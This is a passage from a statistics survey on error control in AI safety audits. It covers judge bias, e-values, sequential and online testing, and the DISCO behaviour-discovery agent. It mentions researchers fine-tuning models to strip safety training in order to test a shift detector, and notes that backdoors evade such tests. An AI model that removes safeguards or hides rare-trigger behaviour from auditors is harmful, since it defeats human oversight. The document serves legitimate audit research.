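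The framework extends to clustered questions by adding a random effect for each cluster, but it must also keep the question effect. An initial version with subject effects alone gave a standard error of 1.57 points for a difference between models, and adding the question effect reduced this to 1.30. Even then, one of the three significant pairs was no longer significant, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033. These methods also treat yes-or-no scores as approximately continuous, which is harder to defend at a 2% harmful rate than at 25% accuracy.

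### Judge errors come before the correction

Every correction starts from p-values, and a biased judge can make all of those p-values wrong. In the earlier example, the judge caught 90% of harmful responses but also marked 2% of harmless ones as harmful, so a model with a 1% harmful rate appeared to exceed the 2% tolerance. With 2,000 prompts, the evaluator would flag this acceptable model about 79% of the time at the 0.05 level, and still about half the time after a Bonferroni correction for eight probes.

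Comparisons between models are safer if the judge makes errors at the same rate on each. The measured difference is then 0.88 times the true one, so equal models still look equal on average. Comparisons can mislead when the judge's error rates depend on the model, perhaps because one model writes longer answers. If two models both have a 1% harmful rate, but the judge wrongly marks 2% of one model's harmless responses and 4% of the other's, the chance of a significant difference is about 63% with 1,000 prompts and independent results. Correcting for 15 pairs lowers the chance to 26%, but with 5,000 prompts it is 99% even after the correction.

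Arawjo shows this happening with real judges. Six language models scored 860 essays that English learners wrote on four topics, and the models' average scores agreed well with human raters on a random sample. The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics still differed significantly after Holm's correction. But the human scores for all 860 essays did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47).

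A judge that agrees well with humans can still produce false positives. In Arawjo's simulations with scores from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was very high, at about 0.8 to 0.9 on the usual scales. This is probably because a consistent bias is easier to detect when there is less random noise. For yes-or-no scores, better agreement reduced false positives, but one judge with an agreement of 0.81 still produced them 37% of the time.

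### Correcting the judge with human labels

The *evalstats* library corrects for judge bias with a method called prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the responses, and the software compares their labels with the judge's scores. The corrected rate is:

human average on the labelled responses + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled responses − judge's average on the labelled ones)

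The weight λ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how well the judge predicts the human labels. When λ is zero, the estimate uses only the human labels. The judge's bias cancels because it affects both averages in the brackets. The software also includes the uncertainty from the small labelled sample in the p-values before correcting for multiple comparisons. In the essay example, the corrected p-value was 0.31. Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected overall test was significant 5% of the time.

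The benefit of adding the judge's scores to the human labels depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the two. If n of N responses have human labels, those labels combined with the judge's scores are about as informative as n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)) human labels alone. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2.

In the 1% example, about two thirds of the responses the judge marks as harmful are harmless, so its ρ² is only 0.27 even though it seems accurate. If people label 300 of 2,000 responses, the judge's scores on the other 1,700 are worth about 90 extra human labels.

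Rare harms also need more labels than the minimum of 30 per model that Arawjo recommends. At a 1% harmful rate, 30 random responses contain no harmful ones 74% of the time. Having people check every response the judge marks as harmful, plus a random sample of the rest, would find more of the judge's errors. But the software's correction assumes that each model's labelled responses are a simple random sample, and Arawjo leaves other designs to future work. For yes-or-no scores, Arawjo validated corrected versions of only two tests, both t-tests, which may be unreliable when harmful responses are very rare.

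### What official and expert guidance covers

Recent guidance gives little specific help with comparing many models. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by the US standards institute NIST, introduces NIST AI 800-3, a guide to statistical models for AI evaluation. The announcement lists three common problems: unstated assumptions, confusion between different notions of performance, and poor estimates of uncertainty. It does not list multiple comparisons, although the guide's example has 22 models and therefore 231 possible pairs on each benchmark.

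In the announcement, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second. An evaluator who corrects for 231 comparisons therefore still has to say which kind of accuracy each claim is about.

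In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance on automated evaluation. The network consists of government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and mentions power analysis for judging whether a benchmark has enough items. It explicitly excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results, so it isn't meant as guidance on which correction a red team should use.

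*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) addresses the issue, but for trials that measure how access to AI affects people. It calls for "appropriate treatment of multiple outcomes and analyses" and sets a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims. That level gives the same protection as a Bonferroni correction at 5% for ten tests. It would be too lenient for comparing every pair of six models on eight probes, because 120 independent tests at that level would have up to a 45% chance of producing at least one false difference.

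## Audits that continue over time: e-values and repeated testing

Most of the methods described so far assume that the evaluator chooses the number of prompts in advance and runs the tests once. In practice, auditors often check results as they arrive and stop when the results look significant, and developers rerun the same tests at every release.

Checking a single test repeatedly as data arrive raises its error rate. Suppose a probe is exactly at the 2% tolerance. An auditor who calculates the p-value once, after 200 prompts, has a 4.9% chance of a false flag. If the auditor recalculates it after every prompt and stops the first time it is at or below 0.05, the chance of a false flag within 200 prompts rises to 17%. With no limit on the number of prompts, a false flag is eventually certain.

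Each rerun of a test battery adds another chance of a false alarm. If a developer runs one probe with new prompts at each of twelve releases, and the model stays exactly at tolerance, twelve independent tests at the 0.05 level have up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Running Holm on the whole battery at each release doesn't prevent this, because each release still has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and those chances accumulate across releases.

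### A betting account

The auditor can solve the first problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an account worth 1 and bets that a probe's harmful rate is 5%, not 2%. Each harmful response multiplies the account by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet is fair, and if the true rate is lower, the auditor loses on average.

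The value of the account after a fixed number of prompts is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The running account is an e-process, which means that this bound holds whenever the auditor stops, as long as the decision to stop uses only results already seen.

By Ville's inequality, an e-process has at most a probability of α of ever reaching 1/α when the null hypothesis is true. Suppose an auditor stops as soon as the e-process reaches 20. If that happened in more than 5% of audits where the null is true, the average final value would exceed 20 × 0.05, or 1, which is impossible because an e-process has an average of at most 1 under the null. An auditor who flags a probe when its e-process reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of flagging it falsely, however often they check.

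These are the accounts for the eight probes after 200 prompts:

| Probe | Harmful responses | p-value | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 0.00006 | 1,147 |
| B | 12 | 0.00079 | 173 |
| C | 11 | 0.0025 | 67 |
| D | 10 | 0.0075 | 26 |
| E | 9 | 0.020 | 10 |
| F | 8 | 0.049 | 3.9 |
| G | 5 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| H | 4 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

Four accounts are above 20, whereas six p-values are below 0.05. Fewer accounts pass because the test must stay valid whenever the auditor stops. The auditor can therefore keep testing E and F, which would have invalidated their p-values, and can stop early on the worst probes. The account for a probe with a true rate of 7% typically reaches 20 after about 85 prompts.

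The choice of bet affects power. A probe with a true rate of 3% is over tolerance, but with this bet its account tends to shrink because the many small losses outweigh the occasional gains, so the auditor would probably never flag it. One remedy is to adjust each bet using earlier results, as the next two audits do.

### Detecting a change in behaviour

A developer who fine-tunes a model may want to know whether its behaviour has changed in unrelated areas, and a regulator may want to check that a deployed model still behaves like the version that was certified. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) designed a betting test for both purposes in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The test needs only the models' responses and a program that scores them from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.

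The null hypothesis is that the two models' score distributions are at most a distance ε apart. To measure the distance, imagine feeding both models' scores to a neural network and comparing its average outputs. The distance is the largest gap that any network of a given type could produce. The test works as follows:

1. Send a new batch of prompts to both models and score the responses.
2. Feed the scores to a small network, φ, which the auditor has trained on earlier batches to tell the models apart.
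3. For each prompt, multiply the account by (1 + φ(original model's score) − φ(changed model's score)) / exp(ε).
4. Report a change if the account reaches 20. Otherwise retrain the network and continue.

The network's outputs stay between −½ and ½, so the account can't become negative. Under the null hypothesis, the average difference between the two outputs is at most ε, so the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1. Poor training makes the bets worse but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

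(Richter and colleagues define an e-process too loosely, requiring an expected value of at most 1 only at each fixed time. An account worth 20 at one random moment out of twenty, and nothing at the others, would meet that definition and still reach 20 every time. Their own account is valid because each bet is fair given all the earlier results.)

They tested the method on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters. They removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning it on unsafe answers, saved ten versions along the way, and compared the toxicity of each version with that of the original. With ε set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least changed versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes, often only hundreds.

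To measure false alarms, they compared each model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts. The betting test raised one false alarm in 72 runs across the three models. An ordinary test of whether two samples have the same distribution, repeated after every 25 prompts, raised four. Four in 72 is only 5.6%, which is weak evidence for their claim that repeated testing inflates errors. The ordinary test may have raised unusually few false alarms here because both sets of responses came from the same prompts. The betting test's guarantee comes from the mathematics, and 72 runs are too few to confirm it.

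In a second experiment, the test allowed for some change, up to a tolerance ε. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, such as translation and writing code, and all five versions became more toxic. The most toxic version was fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. With ε set to 0.0038, the estimated effect of changing Llama 3's sampling settings, the test detected all five versions in every run.

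The tolerance, ε, is the hardest part of the test to interpret. In one case study, the estimated distances for two of the altered models kept growing as the network got more training data, so a figure such as 0.0038 depends on the network, the sample size and the models. In another experiment, ε was set by measuring how much adding worked examples to the prompt changed a model's translations. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, ε was 0.0072, and the test could distinguish the model from a better translator after about 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter version, ε was 0.0604, and the test found no difference from another model in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, even though the other model's average translation score was about 55% higher.

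The test also responds to improvements, so a detected change is not necessarily harmful. It is poorly suited to finding backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only on rare inputs. It can cover several behaviours at once if the network receives all their scores, but only with one overall tolerance. An auditor who wants a separate tolerance for each of eight behaviours needs eight tests, and with a Bonferroni correction each test's account must reach 160 instead of 20.

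### An auditor who chooses each test along the way

Skilled red-teamers usually look at what has failed so far and test similar cases next, rather than following a fixed list. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows how an auditor who works this way can still reach a valid conclusion from a few dozen observations.

The method tests two null hypotheses. The "model's null" is that the system meets a performance threshold, such as 85% accuracy, on every group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the total. Rejecting it means a failure mode exists. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set budget of tests and keep choosing failing groups from then on. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

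At each step, the auditor picks a group, draws an input from it at random and scores the response. If the model's null is true, the chance of a correct answer is at least 85% whichever group the auditor picks, so past results can guide the choice without making the bet unfair. In the simplest version of the test, the auditor bets on a fixed lower accuracy, such as 60%. Each wrong answer then multiplies the account by 0.40/0.15, or 2.7, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. Five wrong answers out of ten bring the account to 24, which is enough to reject the model's null.

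This guarantee requires questions to be drawn at random. A system with 95% accuracy may still always get certain questions wrong, and an auditor who picked those by hand could reject the null even though the system performs acceptably on every large group. A red-teamer who writes each prompt to be as damaging as possible therefore can't use the guarantee without first defining a population of prompts to sample from.

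Zhou and colleagues improve the simple version in two ways. They replace the fixed 60% with an estimate based on earlier answers, and they allow for the time an auditor needs to find a weak group. If the first 30 questions come from groups with 92% accuracy, the simple account typically falls to about 0.0007 and must then grow by a factor of 28,000 to reach 20. The changepoint version divides the initial stake among many possible starting times. If 50 starting times get equal shares, the share that begins at question 31 needs to grow only by a factor of 1,000, and shares with nearby starting times also help.

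The auditor's null is harder to test, because a strategy that has found nothing so far may still succeed later. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before the budget runs out. Their method therefore waits until then to bet that the chosen groups are good enough. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because their nulls can't both be true.

However, both can be false. A model may have a failure mode that the auditor never finds, or finds and then abandons. Rejecting the auditor's null proves only that at least one group chosen after the budget ran out met the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass rules out failure modes only for an auditor who is sure to find one eventually if any exist, and only in the limit of a very large budget. With their budget of 40 tests, a pass is much weaker than the certificates described earlier.

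The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a system that did badly in chemistry. The version with both improvements had the highest power of the adaptive tests. An auditor who already knew the weak group could reject the model's null hypothesis after 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who followed a fixed plan found fewer failures, so the system often passed their audits despite the weakness.

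No method reported a failure mode when the simulated system had none. But that system was between 92% and 96% accurate in chemistry, well above the 85% threshold. A system exactly at the threshold would have been a harder test of the false alarm rate.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its agreement with human annotators was 88% overall and ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. With a threshold of 83%, the version with both improvements again had the highest power among the methods that were not given the weak categories in advance. The adaptive auditor came to sample mostly from the categories with low agreement.

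Detecting rare harms takes more data than these examples suggest. If a probe has a tolerance of 2% and a true rate of 5%, an auditor who bets on exactly 5% typically needs about 185 prompts to reach an e-value of 20.

### Controlling the FWER with e-values

Both audits test one or two hypotheses. For a whole battery, *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) combines betting accounts with closed testing, the method behind Holm's procedure. An average of e-values is also an e-value, regardless of how the probes depend on each other, because if each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so does their average. The evaluator can therefore test each subset of probes by checking whether its average account is at least 20.

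Using this average for every subset gives the e-Holm procedure, which Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang had studied earlier. Hartog and Lei show that it reduces to one threshold:

1. For every account below 20, calculate how far it falls short.
2. Add these shortfalls to 20.
3. Flag every probe whose account is at or above the total.

In the example, E, F, G and H fall short by 9.9, 16.1, 19.8 and 19.9, so the threshold is about 86 and the evaluator flags A and B. The evaluator would also flag C if its account were 100. If the evaluator instead used the inverses of the accounts as p-values in the ordinary Holm procedure, the third-largest account would have to reach 120.

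Holm with the exact p-values flagged probes A to D, two more than e-Holm did. Hartog and Lei acknowledge that good p-values can be much more powerful when the sample size is fixed, so e-Holm is mainly worth using when the evaluator wants to check results early or keep testing. The chance that e-Holm flags any probe within tolerance at any point in the audit is then at most 5%.

Using e-Holm this way requires every bet to be fair given the results from all the probes so far. If two probes score the same response, the evaluator must update both accounts together, because a harmful score on one may make a harmful score on the other more likely. The evaluator must also use the accounts' current values, not their earlier peaks. With independent probes, using peaks weakens the guarantee only slightly, raising the limit on the FWER from 5% to about 5.5% for two probes within tolerance.

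E-values also let the evaluator choose the error level after seeing the data. In the example, e-Holm would still flag A at a level of 0.0056, so the evaluator could report that stricter level. If each evaluation with a false flag carries a penalty of 1 divided by the reported level, the average penalty across all evaluations is guaranteed to be at most 1. Holm with ordinary p-values does not have this guarantee.

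### Spending an error budget over many releases

E-Holm needs a fixed set of probes, but a developer may not know how many releases or new probes will follow. The developer can still control the FWER at α = 5% over an endless series of tests by choosing test levels that add up to no more than 5%. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (Robertson and Wason, 2018) gives the example of testing the i-th hypothesis at level 6α/(π²i²). The twelfth test then has a level of only 0.0002, and power keeps falling towards zero with later tests.

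Alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, allows testing to continue by controlling a version of the FDR instead. *PAPRIKA* (2020) describes it as an investment problem. The analyst starts with an error budget, uses part of it on each test, and regains some with each discovery.

LORD++ is a later rule of this kind. With α at 5%, suppose the developer starts with a budget of 0.025. The developer spends 61% of it on the first test, 15% on the second, 7% on the third, and so on, in the proportions 6/(π²i²). The first flag adds another 0.025 and each later flag adds 0.05, which the developer spreads over the tests that follow in the same proportions. This is what happens if the eight probes arrive one at a time in a mixed order:

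| Test | Probe | p-value | Level | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 0.57 | 0.0152 | no |
| 2 | B | 0.00079 | 0.0038 | yes |
| 3 | E | 0.020 | 0.0169 | no |
| 4 | G | 0.37 | 0.0047 | no |
| 5 | A | 0.00006 | 0.0023 | yes |
| 6 | D | 0.0075 | 0.0318 | yes |
| 7 | F | 0.049 | 0.0389 | no |
| 8 | C | 0.0025 | 0.0116 | yes |

The developer sets the level for the third test at 0.0169, which is 7% of the original 0.025 plus 61% of the 0.025 gained by flagging B. The levels used so far never add up to more than 0.05 times the number of flags, or 0.05 if there are none. The expected number of false flags is at most the sum of the levels for the probes within tolerance. These two bounds are the idea behind the FDR guarantee, although the full proof requires independent p-values.

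LORD++'s results depend heavily on the order of the tests. If the same p-values arrive from smallest to largest, it flags A to E, the same as BH. If they arrive from largest to smallest, it flags only A, because by then seven tests have used up most of the budget.

SAFFRON, an adaptive version of LORD++, uses none of the error budget on a test whose p-value is below a chosen cutoff, such as 0.5. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses it to keep a running list of confirmed side effects. Safety probes well within tolerance usually have large p-values, so a battery of mostly safe probes would still use up the budget. ADDIS may suit such a battery better. According to *Online error control for platform trials* (2022), it discards the weakest signals, and the related ADDIS-spending method controls the FWER.

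Successive releases often share prompts and training data, so their p-values are unlikely to be independent. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends the FDR guarantee to some forms of positive dependence between nearby tests. With e-values, the developer needs no such condition. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023) introduces e-LOND, which works under any dependence:

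1. Before testing, choose a share γ for each test, with all the shares adding up to 1.
2. Set the level for test t to α × γ for that test × (number of flags so far + 1).
3. Flag the probe if its e-value is at least 1 divided by that level.

The proof starts with a false flag on test t, which makes up at most 1/(earlier flags + 1) of the final list. Its e-value is at least 1/level, so the level times the e-value is at least 1. Multiplying the first bound by this product shows that the flag's share of the list is at most α × γ × the e-value, which averages at most α × γ. Summing over all tests, the average share of false flags on the list is at most α.

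If a developer plans to test one probe at each of twelve releases, each share can be 1/12. The e-value must then reach 240 for the first flag, 120 for the second and 80 for the third. Reaching these thresholds takes fewer extra prompts than their size suggests, because a failing probe's e-value grows exponentially with the number of prompts. With the bet used earlier, a probe with a true rate of 7% typically needs about 155 prompts to reach 240, compared with 85 to reach 20.

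Releases can also overlap, so one audit begins before another ends. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) adapts a version of e-LOND to experiments in which new treatments start while earlier ones are still running. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Park et al., 2026) suggests e-LOND for model updates that arrive one after another, and a related procedure, e-BH, for updates evaluated as a set.

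e-LOND allows the e-values to depend on each other, but each one must still be valid for its own hypothesis. If a developer trains a new release on the prompts from the last audit and then tests it on the same prompts, the measured harmful rate will probably be too low, and no choice of thresholds would correct that.

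## An agent that invents its own hypotheses: DISCO

The adaptive auditors described above choose which groups of inputs to test from groups that someone else has defined. A language model can invent the hypotheses as well. For example, it can be told to find out when an image model draws orange cats, and it can then send prompts, study the images and propose a general rule. Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call this task behaviour discovery. The model that searches is the discovery agent, and the model it studies is the target.

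A discovery is a failure mode, meaning a rule about which prompts produce harmful responses. A single prompt that gets such a response is a failure case. Proving a rule takes evidence about rates, so each proposed rule comes with a null hypothesis, such as "when asked to summarise a famous novel, the model writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time". Rejecting the null counts as a discovery. A developer may find a failure mode easier to fix than a failure case, because the rule describes what needs to change.

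An agent that reads a few dozen responses can easily see a pattern that arose by chance. Correcting for this is difficult because the agent writes its hypotheses as it goes, so nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

### How often agents report false patterns

Madras and colleagues measured the error rate of existing agents on five tasks:

| Task | Example of a null hypothesis | Query budget | Queries per batch |
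|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | The recipe is longer in French than in English for at most 10% of requests | 900 | 30 |
| Hedging | At most 33% of answers on a contested topic contain no hedging words | 600 | 20 |
| Cats | At most 20% of the cats drawn are orange | 400 | 20 |
| Handedness | At least 10% of the people drawn use their left hand | 400 | 20 |
| Symmetry | The model mirrors a pattern correctly at least 90% of the time | 400 | 50 |

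The first two tasks use text and the other three use images. The word count task separately used a Gemini, a GPT and a Claude model as the discovery agent, which makes four text settings in all.

The researchers ran five methods from earlier work, none of which uses a statistical test. In self-report, the agent asks the target to describe its own behaviour. In uniform probing, it spreads its queries evenly over a fixed list of categories. In repeated-sample probing, it covers fewer categories but asks each query several times. In adaptive red teaming, it writes each batch of queries after reading the responses to the previous batch. The investigator agent does the same and also keeps a log of everything it has seen.

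No list of the targets' true behaviours exists, so Madras and colleagues tried to replicate each reported pattern. For each pattern, an agent with no memory of the search wrote 100 new queries, scored the responses and calculated a p-value. They counted a pattern as verified if its p-value was at most 0.05, and estimated the FDR with Storey's method, which doubles the share of p-values above 0.5 and caps the result at 100%.

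On text, the average FDR ranged from 27% for the investigator agent to 93% for self-report. On images, it ranged from 51% to 67%. The range of 40% to 95% given in the first section combines all the tasks. These estimates are rough because a badly wrong claim almost always gets a p-value above 0.5, so Storey's method counts it nearly twice. Counting every unverified pattern as false gives a range of 38% to 84% on text, but this treats real effects that are too small to replicate with 100 queries as errors.

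The results also varied widely between agents. On the word-count task, adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 8% with Claude as the discovery agent and 83% with Gemini. A team that measured its agent's reliability on one task, or with one model, would know little about its reliability on other tasks or with other models.

Some of the false patterns sounded plausible. According to one target's self-report, it often failed to mirror patterns that were dense, fragmented or on dark backgrounds. When the verifying agent tested this, the target succeeded 99 times out of 100.

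### The e-BH procedure

An agent's hypotheses often overlap, and the result for one influences which it tests next. A correction therefore has to work however the results depend on each other. Wang and Ramdas (2020) provide one in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. Their e-BH procedure is a version of BH for e-values:

1. Sort the K e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest position k at which the e-value is at least K/(kα).
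3. Reject the hypotheses with the k largest e-values.

With eight hypotheses and α at 5%, a single rejection requires an e-value of at least 160, two rejections require at least 80 each, and eight require at least 20 each. As Wang points out, this is the same as running BH on the inverses of the e-values.

The proof resembles the one for e-LOND. If e-BH rejects R hypotheses, each rejected hypothesis has an e-value E of at least K/(αR). Each false rejection therefore makes up a share 1/R of the rejections, which is at most αE/K. Because E averages at most 1 for a true null, each true null adds at most α/K to the FDR, and together they add at most α.

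This argument adds up averages, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when its parts are related. BH lacks this protection because a p-value limits how often a false rejection happens, but not how many rejections are made in the same run. Dependence can therefore concentrate false rejections in the runs with short lists of rejections. An e-value large enough to cause a rejection when the list is short must be rare, because otherwise its average would exceed 1.

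Small errors in the e-values also raise the FDR limit only slightly. If the e-values of true nulls average up to 1.1 instead of 1, the limit rises from 5% to 5.5%. Wang and Ramdas know of no equally simple result for BH. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that the proof only requires these averages to sum to at most the number of hypotheses, so one e-value can average above 1 if others are small enough.

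### Turning p-values into e-values

Most statistical tests produce p-values, which an evaluator can convert to e-values with a function called a p-to-e calibrator. Madras and colleagues use E = κp^(κ − 1), where the evaluator fixes κ between 0 and 1 in advance. *E-values* (2019) shows why this is valid. The area under the curve between p = 0 and p = 1 is 1, so if the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, E averages 1. If p-values tend to be larger, E averages less than 1.

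With κ = 0.5, the formula becomes E = 0.5/√p. The table applies it to the eight probes. For the last column, the evaluator ran a second, independent batch of 200 prompts, which happened to give the same p-values, and multiplied each probe's two e-values.

| Probe | p-value in each batch | E-value after one batch | E-value after two batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00006 | 65 | 4,169 |
| B | 0.00079 | 18 | 318 |
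| C | 0.0025 | 9.9 | 99 |
| D | 0.0075 | 5.8 | 33 |
| E | 0.020 | 3.5 | 12 |
| F | 0.049 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| G | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| H | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Probes flagged by e-BH at 5% | | 0 | 3 |

After one batch, e-BH flags nothing, whereas BH flagged five probes from the same p-values. After two batches, e-BH flags A, B and C because C's e-value of 99 is above the third threshold of 53. D's e-value of 33 is below the fourth threshold of 40.

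The number of hypotheses the evaluator declares matters just as much. If the evaluator had allowed for 40 hypotheses but tested only these eight, every threshold would be five times as high. A would pass its threshold of 800, but B and C would miss theirs of 400 and 267, so e-BH would flag only A.

Converting p-values to e-values loses much of the evidence. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a similar calibrator that turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 9, which converts back to a p-value of 1/9. Wang and Ramdas say that e-BH usually has no more power than BH when the e-values come from p-values. For testing a simple rate of harmful responses, betting on each response works better. With the betting accounts calculated earlier for these eight probes, e-BH would flag A, B and C after the first batch.

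Wang and Ramdas recover some of the loss with a step called boosting. With eight hypotheses, e-BH treats e-values of 81 and 159 the same, and an e-value below 20 cannot lead to a rejection. Rounding every e-value down to the nearest threshold, or to zero if it is below 20, leaves the average for a true null far below 1. The evaluator can therefore multiply the e-values by a constant chosen to bring the rounded average up to 1. For 0.5/√p and eight hypotheses, the constant is about 6.9. Boosted e-BH then flags A to D after one batch, with D at 40.1 against a threshold of 40. Boosting works under any dependence among the e-values, but the evaluator has to know their distribution under the null hypothesis, or at least a bound on it.

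E-BH also lets people quote part of a list safely, which ordinary BH does not. Wang and Ramdas prove that the FDR guarantee covers any selection, however someone chose it, if every e-value in it is at least K/α divided by the number selected. After two batches, a manager could report B alone, because its e-value of 318 is above the single-result threshold of 160, but could not report C alone, because its e-value is only 99.

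### Testing an agent's hypotheses on new queries

The simplest way to use e-BH with an agent is to split the query budget. The agent uses half for its search and returns a list of patterns, up to a maximum number fixed in advance. The evaluator divides the other half among the listed patterns, tests each one on new queries, converts the p-values to e-values and applies e-BH. On the word-count task, a list of eight patterns would leave about 56 new queries for each.

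Madras and colleagues added this step to all five methods, with a target FDR of 10%. The average FDR on text fell to 2% or less for every method. But the number of verified patterns fell by 36% on average for the same total budget. Uniform probing lost the most on text, dropping from 1.26 verified patterns per run to 0.31, while adaptive red teaming dropped only from 3.14 to 2.62.

On images, self-report with e-BH still had an average FDR of 19%. On the handedness task, four of the five methods had FDRs between 17% and 29%, well above the 10% target. Madras and colleagues suspect that the agents sometimes wrote hypotheses too vague to test properly. If one agent tests a vague hypothesis and another later verifies it under a different reading, they are testing two different hypotheses, and e-BH controls errors only for the first. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the 19%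 average runs from 4% to 34%.

Having to set a maximum list length, K, in advance is also a drawback. Setting it too high makes the thresholds unnecessarily strict, as in the example with 40 hypotheses, and setting it too low forces the evaluator to end the search with budget left. Letting the agent explore freely and then setting K to the number of hypotheses it tested would make K depend on the results.

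Suppose an agent tests patterns one at a time, and none of them is real. Each e-value is either zero or just large enough for a rejection at that point (20 for the first pattern, 40 for the second and so on). The agent stops at the first rejection and reports K as the number of patterns tested so far. Every e-value is valid, but the chance of a false discovery within 30 patterns is 18% instead of 5%. The proof of e-BH fails here because K tends to be small in the runs where a false pattern's e-value is large.

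### How DISCO works

DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with Coarsened e-processes) sets K after the search but limits how the results can influence it. Each hypothesis has a running account that starts at 1, as in the betting tests. A run proceeds as follows:

1. A language model, the selector, either returns to an open hypothesis or proposes a new one.
2. The first time a hypothesis comes up, the agent fixes the statistical test, the baseline rate and the direction of the effect. These stay the same in later rounds.
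3. A separate model call writes a batch of new queries. It gets the hypothesis and the earlier queries for it, but no responses.
4. The target answers, a program or a model scores the answers, and the agent runs the test.
5. The software converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's account by it.
6. If the account has reached an upper limit, or the hypothesis has had its maximum number of batches, the software freezes it, and the agent can't test it again.
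7. The software tells the selector only which range, or bin, each account is in. The selector never sees the exact value or the target's responses.
8. When the budget runs out, the software runs e-BH with K equal to the number of hypotheses tested, at a level adjusted for the search.

In the main experiments, the upper limit was 50 and the maximum was three batches. The agent also dropped any hypothesis whose account fell below 0.99. With κ at 0.5, a p-value above about 0.26 in the first batch is enough to cause this, so roughly three quarters of false patterns would be dropped at that point. The three bins were therefore "weak" (below 0.99), "moderate" and "strong" (50 or more).

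Binning keeps K from depending too closely on any one account. A selector that could see every account exactly might stop opening new hypotheses whenever a false one came close to its threshold. With bins, accounts of 5 and 45 look the same to the selector, so it behaves the same way in both cases. Given a hypothesis's sequence of bins, its exact account gives no further information about how many hypotheses the agent tested. The software can then simulate many false patterns and calculate the average size of their accounts, given their bins.

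### The assumptions and the two theorems

DISCO's guarantees rest on four assumptions:

1. The evaluator fixes the upper limit and the maximum number of batches beforehand, and the agent never returns to a frozen hypothesis.
2. The evaluator also fixes the bins beforehand, and the selector learns nothing about the target's outputs except the bins.
3. The p-values are valid, and for false patterns they follow a known distribution that doesn't depend on the queries. A random adjustment to the p-values can usually make this distribution uniform.
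4. The target has no memory. Its response to a query doesn't depend on the queries, responses or hypotheses that came before.

The fourth assumption holds for a fixed model that starts every conversation afresh, but it would fail if the developer updated the model during the run. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) explains why an assumption like this is necessary. As with e-Holm, each account must be a fair bet given the past results for all the hypotheses, not just its own.

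The first theorem gives a bound on the FDR that the evaluator can calculate before the search. Let M be the average account of a false pattern that has stayed below the upper limit, and let Q be the chance that a false pattern reaches that limit. If the agent can test at most K̄ hypotheses and the evaluator runs e-BH at level α using the number of hypotheses actually tested, the FDR is at most αM + K̄Q. The first term covers runs in which every false pattern stays below the upper limit. The second is a union bound on the chance that at least one reaches it, and counts every discovery in such a run as false.

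The FDR limit depends considerably on the settings. With two bins (below the upper limit, and at or above it), κ at 0.5, an upper limit of 200 and at most three batches, M is about 1 and Q is 0.00006, which gives an FDR limit of 5.2% for 30 hypotheses and α at 5%. With κ at 0.2 and an upper limit of 50, Q rises to 0.0026 and the FDR limit to 12%. The evaluator can compensate by running e-BH at a lower level.

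In the 5.2% case, declaring too many hypotheses does little harm, because K̄ appears only in the small second term. Raising K̄ from 30 to 100 would increase the FDR limit to 5.6%, but it would more than triple the thresholds of ordinary e-BH. Giving the selector more information raises the FDR limit more. In one setting with three bins instead of two, applying the theorem requires assuming that every surviving account is in the highest bin below the upper limit, which makes M 5.3 and the FDR limit 28%.

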